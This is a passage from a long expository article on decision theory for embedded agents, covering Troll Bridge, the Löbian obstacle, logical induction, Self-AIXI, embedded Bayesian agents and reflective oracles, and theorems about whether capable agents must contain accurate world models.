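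A better idea is to have the agent occasionally pick an option at random. An agent that faces the two bills many times will then sometimes take the 10 and see what it gets. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even then, the results of acting at random can differ from the results of acting on purpose. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A theft triggered by a random number might go unpunished, since the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't mind a rare anomaly. The agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then adopts a policy of stealing, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire it.

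The agent could also work out the consequences of each option without using any fact about which one it will choose. It can ask what the universe would pay to any program that took the 10, rather than what follows if *this* program takes it. The answer is $10. Benson-Tilsen notes that this method evaluates every option correctly when the payoff depends only on what the agent does.

This requires someone to mark where in the universe the agent goes. According to *Embedded Agency*, dividing the world into an agent and a universe with an agent-shaped hole is "most of the work", and an agent that is part of the world isn't given that division. These agents were studied because they could recognise copies of themselves by logic, and the repair gives that up. If the agent substitutes a different program for itself but not for its twin, it treats the twin's choice as fixed and defects, as a causal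 agent would. To change both together, it needs to know which parts of the world count as copies, and MacAskill doubted that this has a definite answer.

Other proposals keep the ordinary conditionals but try to filter out the spurious ones, for instance by proof length. In the comments on his post, Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a filter by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a version that Scott Garrabrant conjectured, using a case in which the payoff depends on whether PA is consistent.

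### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* turns a case of this kind, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, into a test of the repairs. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, that means the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever option has the highest provable payoff. It then reasons as follows about the statement B, "if I cross I get −10":

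1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose I cross.
2. My program crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. PA has therefore proved two different payoffs for crossing. It can also verify that I cross, by tracing my program, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent wades through the stream. Demski objects that it is certain the bridge would explode, when the sensible attitude is to be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the wading itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

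An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross. Demski gives such an agent a version of the chicken rule, which makes it take any option to which it assigns probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar proof shows that the agent is certain the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it would refuse even if the explosion cost only 0.000001. If it thought the chance of an explosion was 1%, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

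Random exploration doesn't help, because the troll can count a random crossing as a bad reason. Demski says, without giving a proof, that an exploring agent with a more realistic way of assigning probabilities to unproved statements might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the proof against crossing and stops.

A reader objected that the agent's reasoning seems sane. If it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it had better not cross. Demski grants that this isn't obviously pathological, at least for the agent that acts only on proofs. But he compares it to a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would go on to lose. She has to work out where the move leads before she can call it bad. An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the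 bridge would be right to expect an explosion, but the agent uses that inference to decide whether to step. Demski sees the same error in an evidential agent that refuses to smoke because of the gene, and calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion".

The troll punishes the agent for how it decides, which arguably makes the case unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. That would excuse a low payoff, but not the agent's certainty that the bridge will explode. The case has a narrow scope, since an agent that learns from rewards without proving anything can start out optimistic and keep crossing.

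*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma about what an agent should do with a proof of its own action. An agent that goes along with the proof is vulnerable to spurious proofs, and one that is willing to defy it, as the chicken rule requires, is vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski thinks spurious proofs are a much more common danger, so he would not drop the chicken rule without a replacement. That replacement might have to be a full theory of what would follow if a program did something it provably doesn't do. *Embedded Agency* treats the problem as evidence that nobody can yet say how an agent that knows its own choice should evaluate the others, not as a prediction that intelligent machines will leave $10 bills on tables.

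### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

Löb's theorem causes a second problem for agents that plan to build successors. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action will achieve its goal. Fallenstein writes the condition as S ⊢ a → G, where S is the agent's proof system, *a* the action and G the goal. Suppose the action is to switch on a successor that uses the same proof system and rule.

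1. The agent knows that the successor will take an action *b* only if S proves b → G.
2. To conclude that *b* will achieve the goal, the agent needs a further step: if S proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. The agent itself reasons in S. By Löb's theorem, S can prove that step only if it can already prove b → G.

So the agent can approve the successor only by checking in advance every action the successor might take. Researchers call this limit the *Löbian obstacle*. It defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think of things the agent can't, as when a chess program designs a stronger one. The obstacle also applies to the agent's own later self, which is a successor that uses the same system. Without checking each future action in advance, the agent can't show that it is safe to leave itself running.

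The agent can trust a system weaker than its own. If it reasons in PA plus the axiom "whatever PA proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses PA alone. But each generation must give up an axiom, so an agent that starts with ten axioms of this kind has none left after ten generations.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, avoids the decline with a non-standard system in which every agent uses the same logic. Each agent's criterion for acting contains a number with no definite value, which one can think of as an unspecified, very large number. Later criteria look stricter, so each agent can accept its successor's, but all the criteria are in effect equivalent. Weaver thinks a standard solution to the problem is unlikely.

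*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of belief instead. The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about PA: if it proves a statement, it can prove that it does so; it can prove that this holds in general; and it can draw conclusions from what it has proved. Standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions about an agent's knowledge and beliefs. They usually also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or that it never believes a contradiction. If the logic allows self-referential sentences, adding either assumption leads to a contradiction by Löb's theorem. The article proposes two logics that avoid this.

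### What probabilities add

An agent whose credences obey the probability rules must be certain of every logical truth, including what its own code will do. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, which relaxes this requirement for agents that need time to think. As Levine explains it, a logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement every day, while a slow process keeps proving new theorems. These prices, which serve as credences, must be set so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading statements. For example, before anyone has computed some distant digit of π, a sensible price for "this digit is a 7" is about 0.1.

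Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an inductor comes to trust its later prices. With Pₙ for the price on day *n* and *m* for a later day, their result says roughly that

Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) > x) ≥ x

This closely resembles the Reflection principle. Conditional on the inductor later pricing A above 0.9, its present price for A is at least about 0.9. The result holds only approximately, and only as *n* grows large. The exact theorem also replaces the sharp condition "above *x*" with a gradual one, because an inductor can't reliably predict which side of a sharp line its prices will fall on. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 0.5" is true exactly when the inductor prices it below 0.5, so, like Bob, it goes against the prediction.

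The proof-based agent needed to know that *everything* its successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules that out. The inductor needs only to expect that statements it later prices above 0.9 will be true at least about 90% of the time, and it can expect this without knowing which statements they will be. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so the obstacle doesn't apply to this kind of trust. The result covers only prices that the same procedure will produce when working properly, so it gives an inductor no reason to trust the beliefs it would hold after taking a drug like LSQ.

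Trusting one's later beliefs also differs from trusting one's later choices. Demski and colleagues, who study choices directly, say that an agent trusts a later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They look for conditions under which updateless agents have this trust, and they present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Suppose the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behavior, not on whether it rewrote itself to produce that behavior. Then for any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it behaves the same way and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust.

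The second theorem is about an agent that decides separately in each situation, and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, loses its memory of that choice, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% confident that it pressed red the first time, the expected payoff is 0.8 × $5 = $4 for red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 for green, so it presses red. This agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The theorem therefore assumes that such situations don't arise, and Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

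Current self-improving AI systems avoid the Löbian obstacle more simply, by not requiring proofs. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have abandoned this requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but uses outside benchmarks to judge whether a change is an improvement. Löb's theorem doesn't block this method, because the system doesn't have to prove its own soundness, but a benchmark score measures only how the new version did on the tasks people chose to test.

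## Agents that learn to predict their own actions

The proof-based agents worked out their choices by reading their own code. An agent can also learn about itself from experience, the same way it learns about everything else. The best-known model of an ideal learner has no self-model, but researchers have since added one.

### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that could learn to act well in any computable environment. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that could be producing its percepts, and it gives simpler ones more weight at the start. A program whose shortest description takes 10 bits starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program starts with about one in a million. After each percept, AIXI raises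 the weights of programs that gave the percept a high probability and lowers the others. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

No machine can run AIXI. A program could approximate AIXI's choices more and more closely, but it could not tell how close it was. Hutter's 2012 paper *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore describes AIXI as more a theory than an algorithm.

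AIXI's hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside, like a player's button presses in a video game, so it assigns no probabilities to what it will do. This causes trouble when the environment contains agents like itself. AIXI considers only computable environments, and it isn't computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI. Two AIXIs that play a game against each other may never learn to predict one another. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter mentioned the alternative of treating the agent's actions as random variables too and conditioning on them.

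### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt and colleagues gave AIXI a self-model. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a second set of hypotheses, about which policy it is running. It gives more weight to the policies that predicted its past actions well, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get from taking that action and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

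This spares the agent from searching through every possible plan. At first it improves on its predicted behavior by one step. Once the self-model has learned to predict these improved choices, improving on them by one more step has the effect of planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's choices eventually become as good as AIXI's, given certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself include the policy it runs. Another is, roughly, that its self-model is not much worse at predicting what it would do in situations it avoids than in situations it enters.

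Professor Procrastinate's choice shows how the assumption about avoided situations can fail. Suppose Self-AIXI is invited to review a book every month, and its self-model assigns a 10% probability to writing the review if it accepts. Writing the review is worth 100, accepting but not writing is worth 0, and declining is worth 50. Self-AIXI therefore values accepting at 10 and declines. If it accepted, it would write the review, since that is worth more than not writing. Its self-prediction is false, but it never finds out because it never accepts.

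*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that Self-AIXI can get stuck in a similar way even if its prior favours simple hypotheses. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that only exotic sets of hypotheses would cause such failures. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, and proves that it then does nearly as well as possible in the long run. In the example, the agent would sometimes accept an invitation by chance, write the review and correct its self-model.

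### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself only on its actions and its beliefs about the environment only on its percepts, so its own choice never gives it evidence about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation with *embedded Bayesian agents*, which have a single set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a *universe* that contains the agent. A universe λ assigns a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes both how the agent behaves and how the world responds.

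Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action and *e* the percept that follows it. The agent chooses like this:

1. It starts with a prior weight w(λ) for each universe and updates the weights on everything in *h*, including its own past actions.
2. Its self-prediction is the weighted average of what the universes predict it will do: ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h).
3. For each action it could take, it supposes that it has taken it and updates the weights on that supposition: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).
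4. It uses the new weights to predict what would follow: ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a).
5. It takes the action that begins the best plan according to these predictions, observes the actual percept and updates again.

Step 3 makes the agent an evidential reasoner, because it treats its action as evidence about which universe it lives in. A causal agent would update the weights only on percepts, not on actions it is only considering.

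Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *r*, whichever choice that is. Then

- cooperating: 3r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r
- defecting: 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better if 3r > 5 − 4r, which means that r must exceed 5/7, or about 0.71.

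The agent's value for *r* comes from its weights. Suppose it considers four universes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When the agent supposes that it cooperates, it rules out the bottom row and rescales the remaining weights of 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, so r = 0.8. Cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8, so the agent cooperates. A causal agent with the same weights gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating whatever it does. It values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it defects.

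Neither player's choice influences the other's in any of the four universes. The choices are connected only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe is real. If the agent gave all four a weight of 0.25, *r* would be 0.5 and it would defect too. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an embedded agent whose prior treats its own policy and its environment as independent behaves exactly like an agent that models only the environment.

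They argue that a good prior will not treat policies and environments as independent, because a universe with two copies of one program takes less information to describe than a universe with two different programs. If each program takes 100 bits, two unrelated programs take about 200, but two copies take little more than 100. They prove that every prior of AIXI's kind links some policies and environments in this way, and that there is no limit to how strong the link can be. This is a good reason to take copies seriously before seeing any evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular opponent is similar to the agent.

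A two-boxer will still object that the agent chooses actions because they are evidence of good outcomes, whether or not they cause those outcomes. Meulemans and colleagues choose evidential supposition because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. A causal theorist can accept both reasons and still deny that the agent's choice is rational.

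### Cooperating against the agent's own forecast

The agent that plans fully chooses by comparing all policies in step 5, including those to which its self-model assigns low probability. It does not use its self-prediction to choose, so it can act against that prediction while it is still learning.

Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. But if the other player is a copy, it cooperates when the agent does, which raises the agent's payoff by 2. Cooperating is therefore better once the agent is more than 50% confident that it is playing a copy.

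Suppose each agent starts with a credence of 0.2 that the other is a copy and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Suppose also that half of all policies, by weight, defect in the first round against a defector, 30% defect in the first two rounds, 20% in the first three and 15% in the first four. The agents then go through these stages:

| Round | Credence that the other is a copy | Credence that it will itself defect | Choice |
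|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | defect |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | defect |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.67 | defect |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.75 | cooperate |

Each time both agents defect, they become more confident that they are copies, because independent players would be less likely to match. Before round 4, each agent's credence that the other is a copy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.56. Each agent also becomes more confident that it will defect. In round 4 it is 75% sure that it will defect, but it cooperates. Both agents cooperate in every later round and learn to predict that they will cooperate.

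The outcome depends on the prior. If policies that always defect against a defector had a combined prior weight of at least 25%, the agents' credence that they face a copy would never exceed 0.5, and they would defect forever.

### The grain of truth

The self-models catch up because the agents satisfy the *grain of truth* condition, which requires an agent's prior to give the true hypothesis positive probability. For an embedded agent, the true hypothesis is the actual universe, including the agent. If the condition holds, the agent's predictions about the whole future almost certainly converge to the actual probabilities. Learners whose hypotheses exclude the truth have no such guarantee. A prior weight of 1/1,024 for the actual universe limits the agent's total expected prediction error to 10 bits, however long it runs.

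These predictions include the agent's own actions. Under this condition, learning makes the agent's self-model and its choices agree, so the agent doesn't need a rule requiring it to do what it predicts.

The condition is hard to satisfy when agents predict one another. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow. Each player's best response to her list may not be on the other player's list. Adding it may change the other player's best response to a policy that is missing from the first player's list, and so on. A similar problem affects joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter described in 2025. It predicts actions and percepts together, much as Hutter had suggested, but its own behavior is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses allow, so it gives no weight to the universe it lives in.

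### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues solved this problem with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device, like the one Slepnev gave his agent. It answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

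Allowing the oracle to randomise prevents contradictions. A program could query the oracle on whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Like Bob, the program makes any definite answer wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

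The same thing happens between two players. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and her opponent wins if they differ. Suppose each asks the oracle whether the other is more than 50% likely to show heads, and plays her best response to the answer. If the matcher were more than 50% likely to show heads, her opponent would certainly show tails. The matcher would then certainly show tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming she is less than 50% likely to show heads leads to a contradiction in the same way. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers each question by flipping a fair coin, so each player shows heads half the time and both predict this correctly.

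Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. An agent with access to one can consider every program with access to the same oracle, including itself. Meulemans and colleagues extend this result to embedded agents, which then satisfy the grain of truth condition even in a universe full of similar agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI and notes that one way of defining Self-AIXI's action values makes it a one-step causal reasoner.

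If a program might run forever without an output, a reflective oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 in any way, which adds arbitrary predictions to the agent's mixture. Meulemans and colleagues therefore construct an alternative oracle that reports the mixture's own predictions and leaves such programs out. But with this oracle, all the agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

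### What the agents converge to

In game theory, a set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing her policy while the others keep theirs. Cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma is never part of a Nash equilibrium, since a player does better by defecting if the other player's choice is fixed. Embedded agents don't treat the other player's choice as fixed, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium.

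A set of policies and beliefs is a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, when it uses its actions as evidence.
- Each agent's predictions about what will happen match the actual probabilities.

The second condition doesn't constrain an agent's predictions about what would follow actions it never takes. An *embedded equilibrium* requires all the agents to make these predictions from the same distribution *q*. This distribution is over the universes that could exist given how the agents are related, for example that all of them run the same program.

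Mutual cooperation between twins is both an embedded equilibrium and a subjective one. Every embedded equilibrium is also subjective, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded, because agents with different private beliefs about unused actions can settle into behavior that no shared *q* supports.

The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which agents see all past actions and know their own payoffs. Suppose each agent plays its best response, satisfies the grain of truth condition and gives every finite history positive probability. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, their policies are best responses to beliefs that lie within ε of the actual probabilities for the rest of the game. If the agents also share the same mixture of universes,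 their behavior comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The theorem does not predict cooperation, because agents that defect forever after starting with too little confidence that they face a copy of themselves are also in a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent that has to learn how its environment works can also cooperate without evidential reasoning. For example, an agent with AIXI's structure could believe that the environment copies its action, and would then cooperate with its twin because it expected its cooperation to cause the twin's. This causal belief would be false, but nothing the agent observed would contradict it.

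### Actions the agent is certain not to take

Like Jeffrey's formula, step 3 of the embedded agent's procedure divides by zero if the agent is certain not to take an action. The convergence theorem avoids this by requiring a positive probability for every history. An agent can meet that requirement by giving some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random. But if that is the only universe in which the agent takes some action, supposing the action will convince it that it lives in the random universe. It will then expect random results, much as the agent that took the right-hand path only when a cosmic ray struck expected disaster there.

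An agent that learns its own policy perfectly also becomes certain, in the limit, that it will not take the other actions. Meulemans and colleagues define its predictions for those actions as the limit of predictions it would make while it still gave them a small probability. Unfortunately, there can be more than one limit. Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that both players almost certainly cooperate. The agent can assign the remaining probability ε in different ways:

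| Where the remaining ε goes | Predicted result of defecting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | cooperate, for 3 |
| Only the agent defects | 5 | defect |

As ε shrinks to zero, the agent becomes certain of mutual cooperation in both cases. The predictions are therefore the same in both limits, but whether the agent should cooperate depends on which limit is taken. In an embedded equilibrium, the shared distribution *q* determines whether it should, but someone has to choose which universes *q* includes.

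Experience does not guarantee good choices either. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike proves that a learner whose predictions converge comes to know the value of what it does, but points out that it need not learn the value of actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents also have to learn their rewards, for any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent that believes any departure from its routine will be a catastrophe never departs, so it never discovers its mistake. Like the agent that took the $5 bill, it predicts its own choice correctly but chooses badly because of what it believes about the alternative.

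### Learning from rewards in Newcomb's problem

A *value-based* reinforcement learner estimates the average reward that follows each action and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. Like most practical learners, it does not reason about universes. In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy, as Newcomb's predictor does. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they proved that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, and that the learner may never reach the best policy.

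Newcomb's problem illustrates the result. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy but can't foresee what it will do in a particular round. If the agent takes one box with probability *x*, she fills the opaque box with probability *x*. The average rewards are

- one box: 1,000,000 × x
- both boxes: 1,000,000 × x + 1,000

An agent that takes one box 90% of the time averages $900,000 when it takes one box and $901,000 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. As it does, both averages fall, but taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better. The agent ends up with about $1,000 a round, when always taking one box would have earned it $1,000,000. It never models the predictor or considers a causal argument. It goes wrong because it compares the average rewards of the two actions under its current policy, when the reward depends mainly on the policy itself.

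The same learner learns to choose differently if the predictor foresees each individual act, including the random ones. If she is right 99% of the time, the average rewards equal the evidential values, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so the learner comes to take one box. Whether it looks like a causal or an evidential agent depends on what the predictor responds to. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma chose the options with the highest expected utility.

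Such small experiments are the closest anyone in this literature comes to implementing these ideas on Newcomb-like problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working agent that handles simple one-step problems of this kind by planning for the worst case across a set of probability distributions. The embedded agents are idealisations that rely on oracles no computer can provide. Their closest practical relatives are game-playing systems such as MuZero, which learn to predict the moves their own planning would choose and then use those predictions to plan. Meulemans and colleagues also compare their agents to language models, which can predict actions and observations in a single sequence. The two are similar in this respect, but the theorems assume exact Bayesian updating and a grain of truth, and training a network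 on data guarantees neither.

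## Why capable agents need accurate models, and how false models persist

An agent that satisfies the grain of truth condition learns to predict well because its prior includes the truth. Other researchers start with an agent that performs well, however it learned to, and try to show that it must have an accurate world model. This would be useful if true, because it is usually easier to check whether an agent succeeds than to find out what it believes.

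### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less than its slogan. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. The theorem's proponents then interpret this policy as a model, in which the action assigned to each state represents that state.

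However, a deterministic policy can assign the same action to every state. Suppose a wine cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as the door is shut. A keeper who always leaves the door shut regulates the temperature perfectly, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from her policy, because it is the same in a heatwave and a frost. Even a policy that varies with the weather need not contain a prediction of future weather.

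### Extracting a model from a policy

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, which requires a stricter definition of a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is used loosely and can cover video generators, learned simulators and even policies. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's *transition probabilities*, which are the chances of each next state given every combination of current state and action. Anyone who has these probabilities can simulate the environment.

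The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can see which state it is in, and it doesn't randomise.
- It accepts goals that consist of subgoals in a fixed order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
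- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. This is the *regret bound*. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The theorem does not specify how the agent was trained or how it works inside. The proof shows how to recover the transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) sketch this method in *General agents need world models*, another version of the same paper.

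Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. We tell it to push the door ten times and achieve one of two goals: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot must begin by beeping if it chooses the first goal or by flashing a light if it chooses the second, so its first move reveals its choice. It can't change the odds that a push opens the door, so its best policy is to choose the more likely result.

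| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | flash |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | beep |

A robot that switches from flashing to beeping at *r* = 3 chooses optimally only if the door opens on about 26% to 36% of pushes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, we could use the switch to estimate the probability to within about one percentage point. We can repeat the procedure for every state and action without seeing the door or the robot's code.

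A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.4, the robot may choose "at most 2", because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It could therefore switch at 2 instead of 3, but not at 1, where the wrong choice would give it less than a fifth of the best achievable chance.

For a true transition probability P, the theorem guarantees that

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

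For the stiff door, with P = 0.3, the largest possible errors are

| | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.007 |
| δ = 0.8 | 0.145 | 0.014 |

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent and as it handles deeper goals. Even an agent that achieves only a fifth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it does so for very deep goals.

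The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for δ = 0.2 and depth 101 is 0.005, which is five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. The theorem also doesn't apply to *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must reach at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. To get through a door at once, for example, a robot only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to succeed.

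Real agents rarely satisfy a regret bound for every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that don't. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on increasingly long records of random movement in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem provided no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggests that the method can work even when an agent doesn't meet the bound for every goal, though the test environment was very small.

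Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot must bet either that the door opens on the next push or that it stays shut for the next *k* pushes. The chance of the first is 0.3, and the chance of the second is 0.343 for *k* = 3 and 0.240 for *k* = 4. A robot that bets on three failures in a row but not on four reveals that the probability of the door opening on a push lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 0.5. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin each time, and its choices would reveal nothing about the probability.

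Cifuentes's extension to environments that the agent can't fully see is harder to interpret, because it applies even if all states look the same to the agent, which seems to leave the agent no way to learn about them. He explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can succeed by wandering at random, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. It needs the hidden probabilities only to decide which alternative to bet on. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying states.

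### A model of the environment, not of the agent

Richens and colleagues claim only that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what it contains. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table that listed the right action for every history and goal. Someone could extract the transition probabilities from the table, even though looking up an action involves no prediction.

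Transition probabilities are also consequence predictions, not self-predictions, since they contain no estimate of whether the robot will push the door. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without a self-model. The theorem also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. This excludes environments that respond to the agent's policy, as Newcomb's predictor does, which are the cases where a self-model matters most.

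The theorem does help with another difficulty from the earlier cases, that an agent may hold absurd beliefs about options it never takes. The agent that took the $5 bill could hold such beliefs because it had only one goal. An agent that must achieve many different goals will need most actions for one goal or another, so if it is badly wrong about them, it will fail at some of those goals.

An agent needs to know less to handle new goals than to handle changes in its environment. Suppose a barometer's reading and the air pressure always move together. As long as they do, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this once someone breaks the barometer. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model of its environment. So an agent that is competent at every goal in one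 environment may still have a model that makes wrong predictions in the next.

Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that doesn't require the agent to succeed. It assumes only that, according to the agent's own model, the agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. If the robot believes that the door opens on 80% of pushes and bets accordingly, the procedure returns about 0.8. The robot's choices alone therefore can't show whether it is right about the door, so someone has to check how often the door opens.

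### Beliefs that nothing tests

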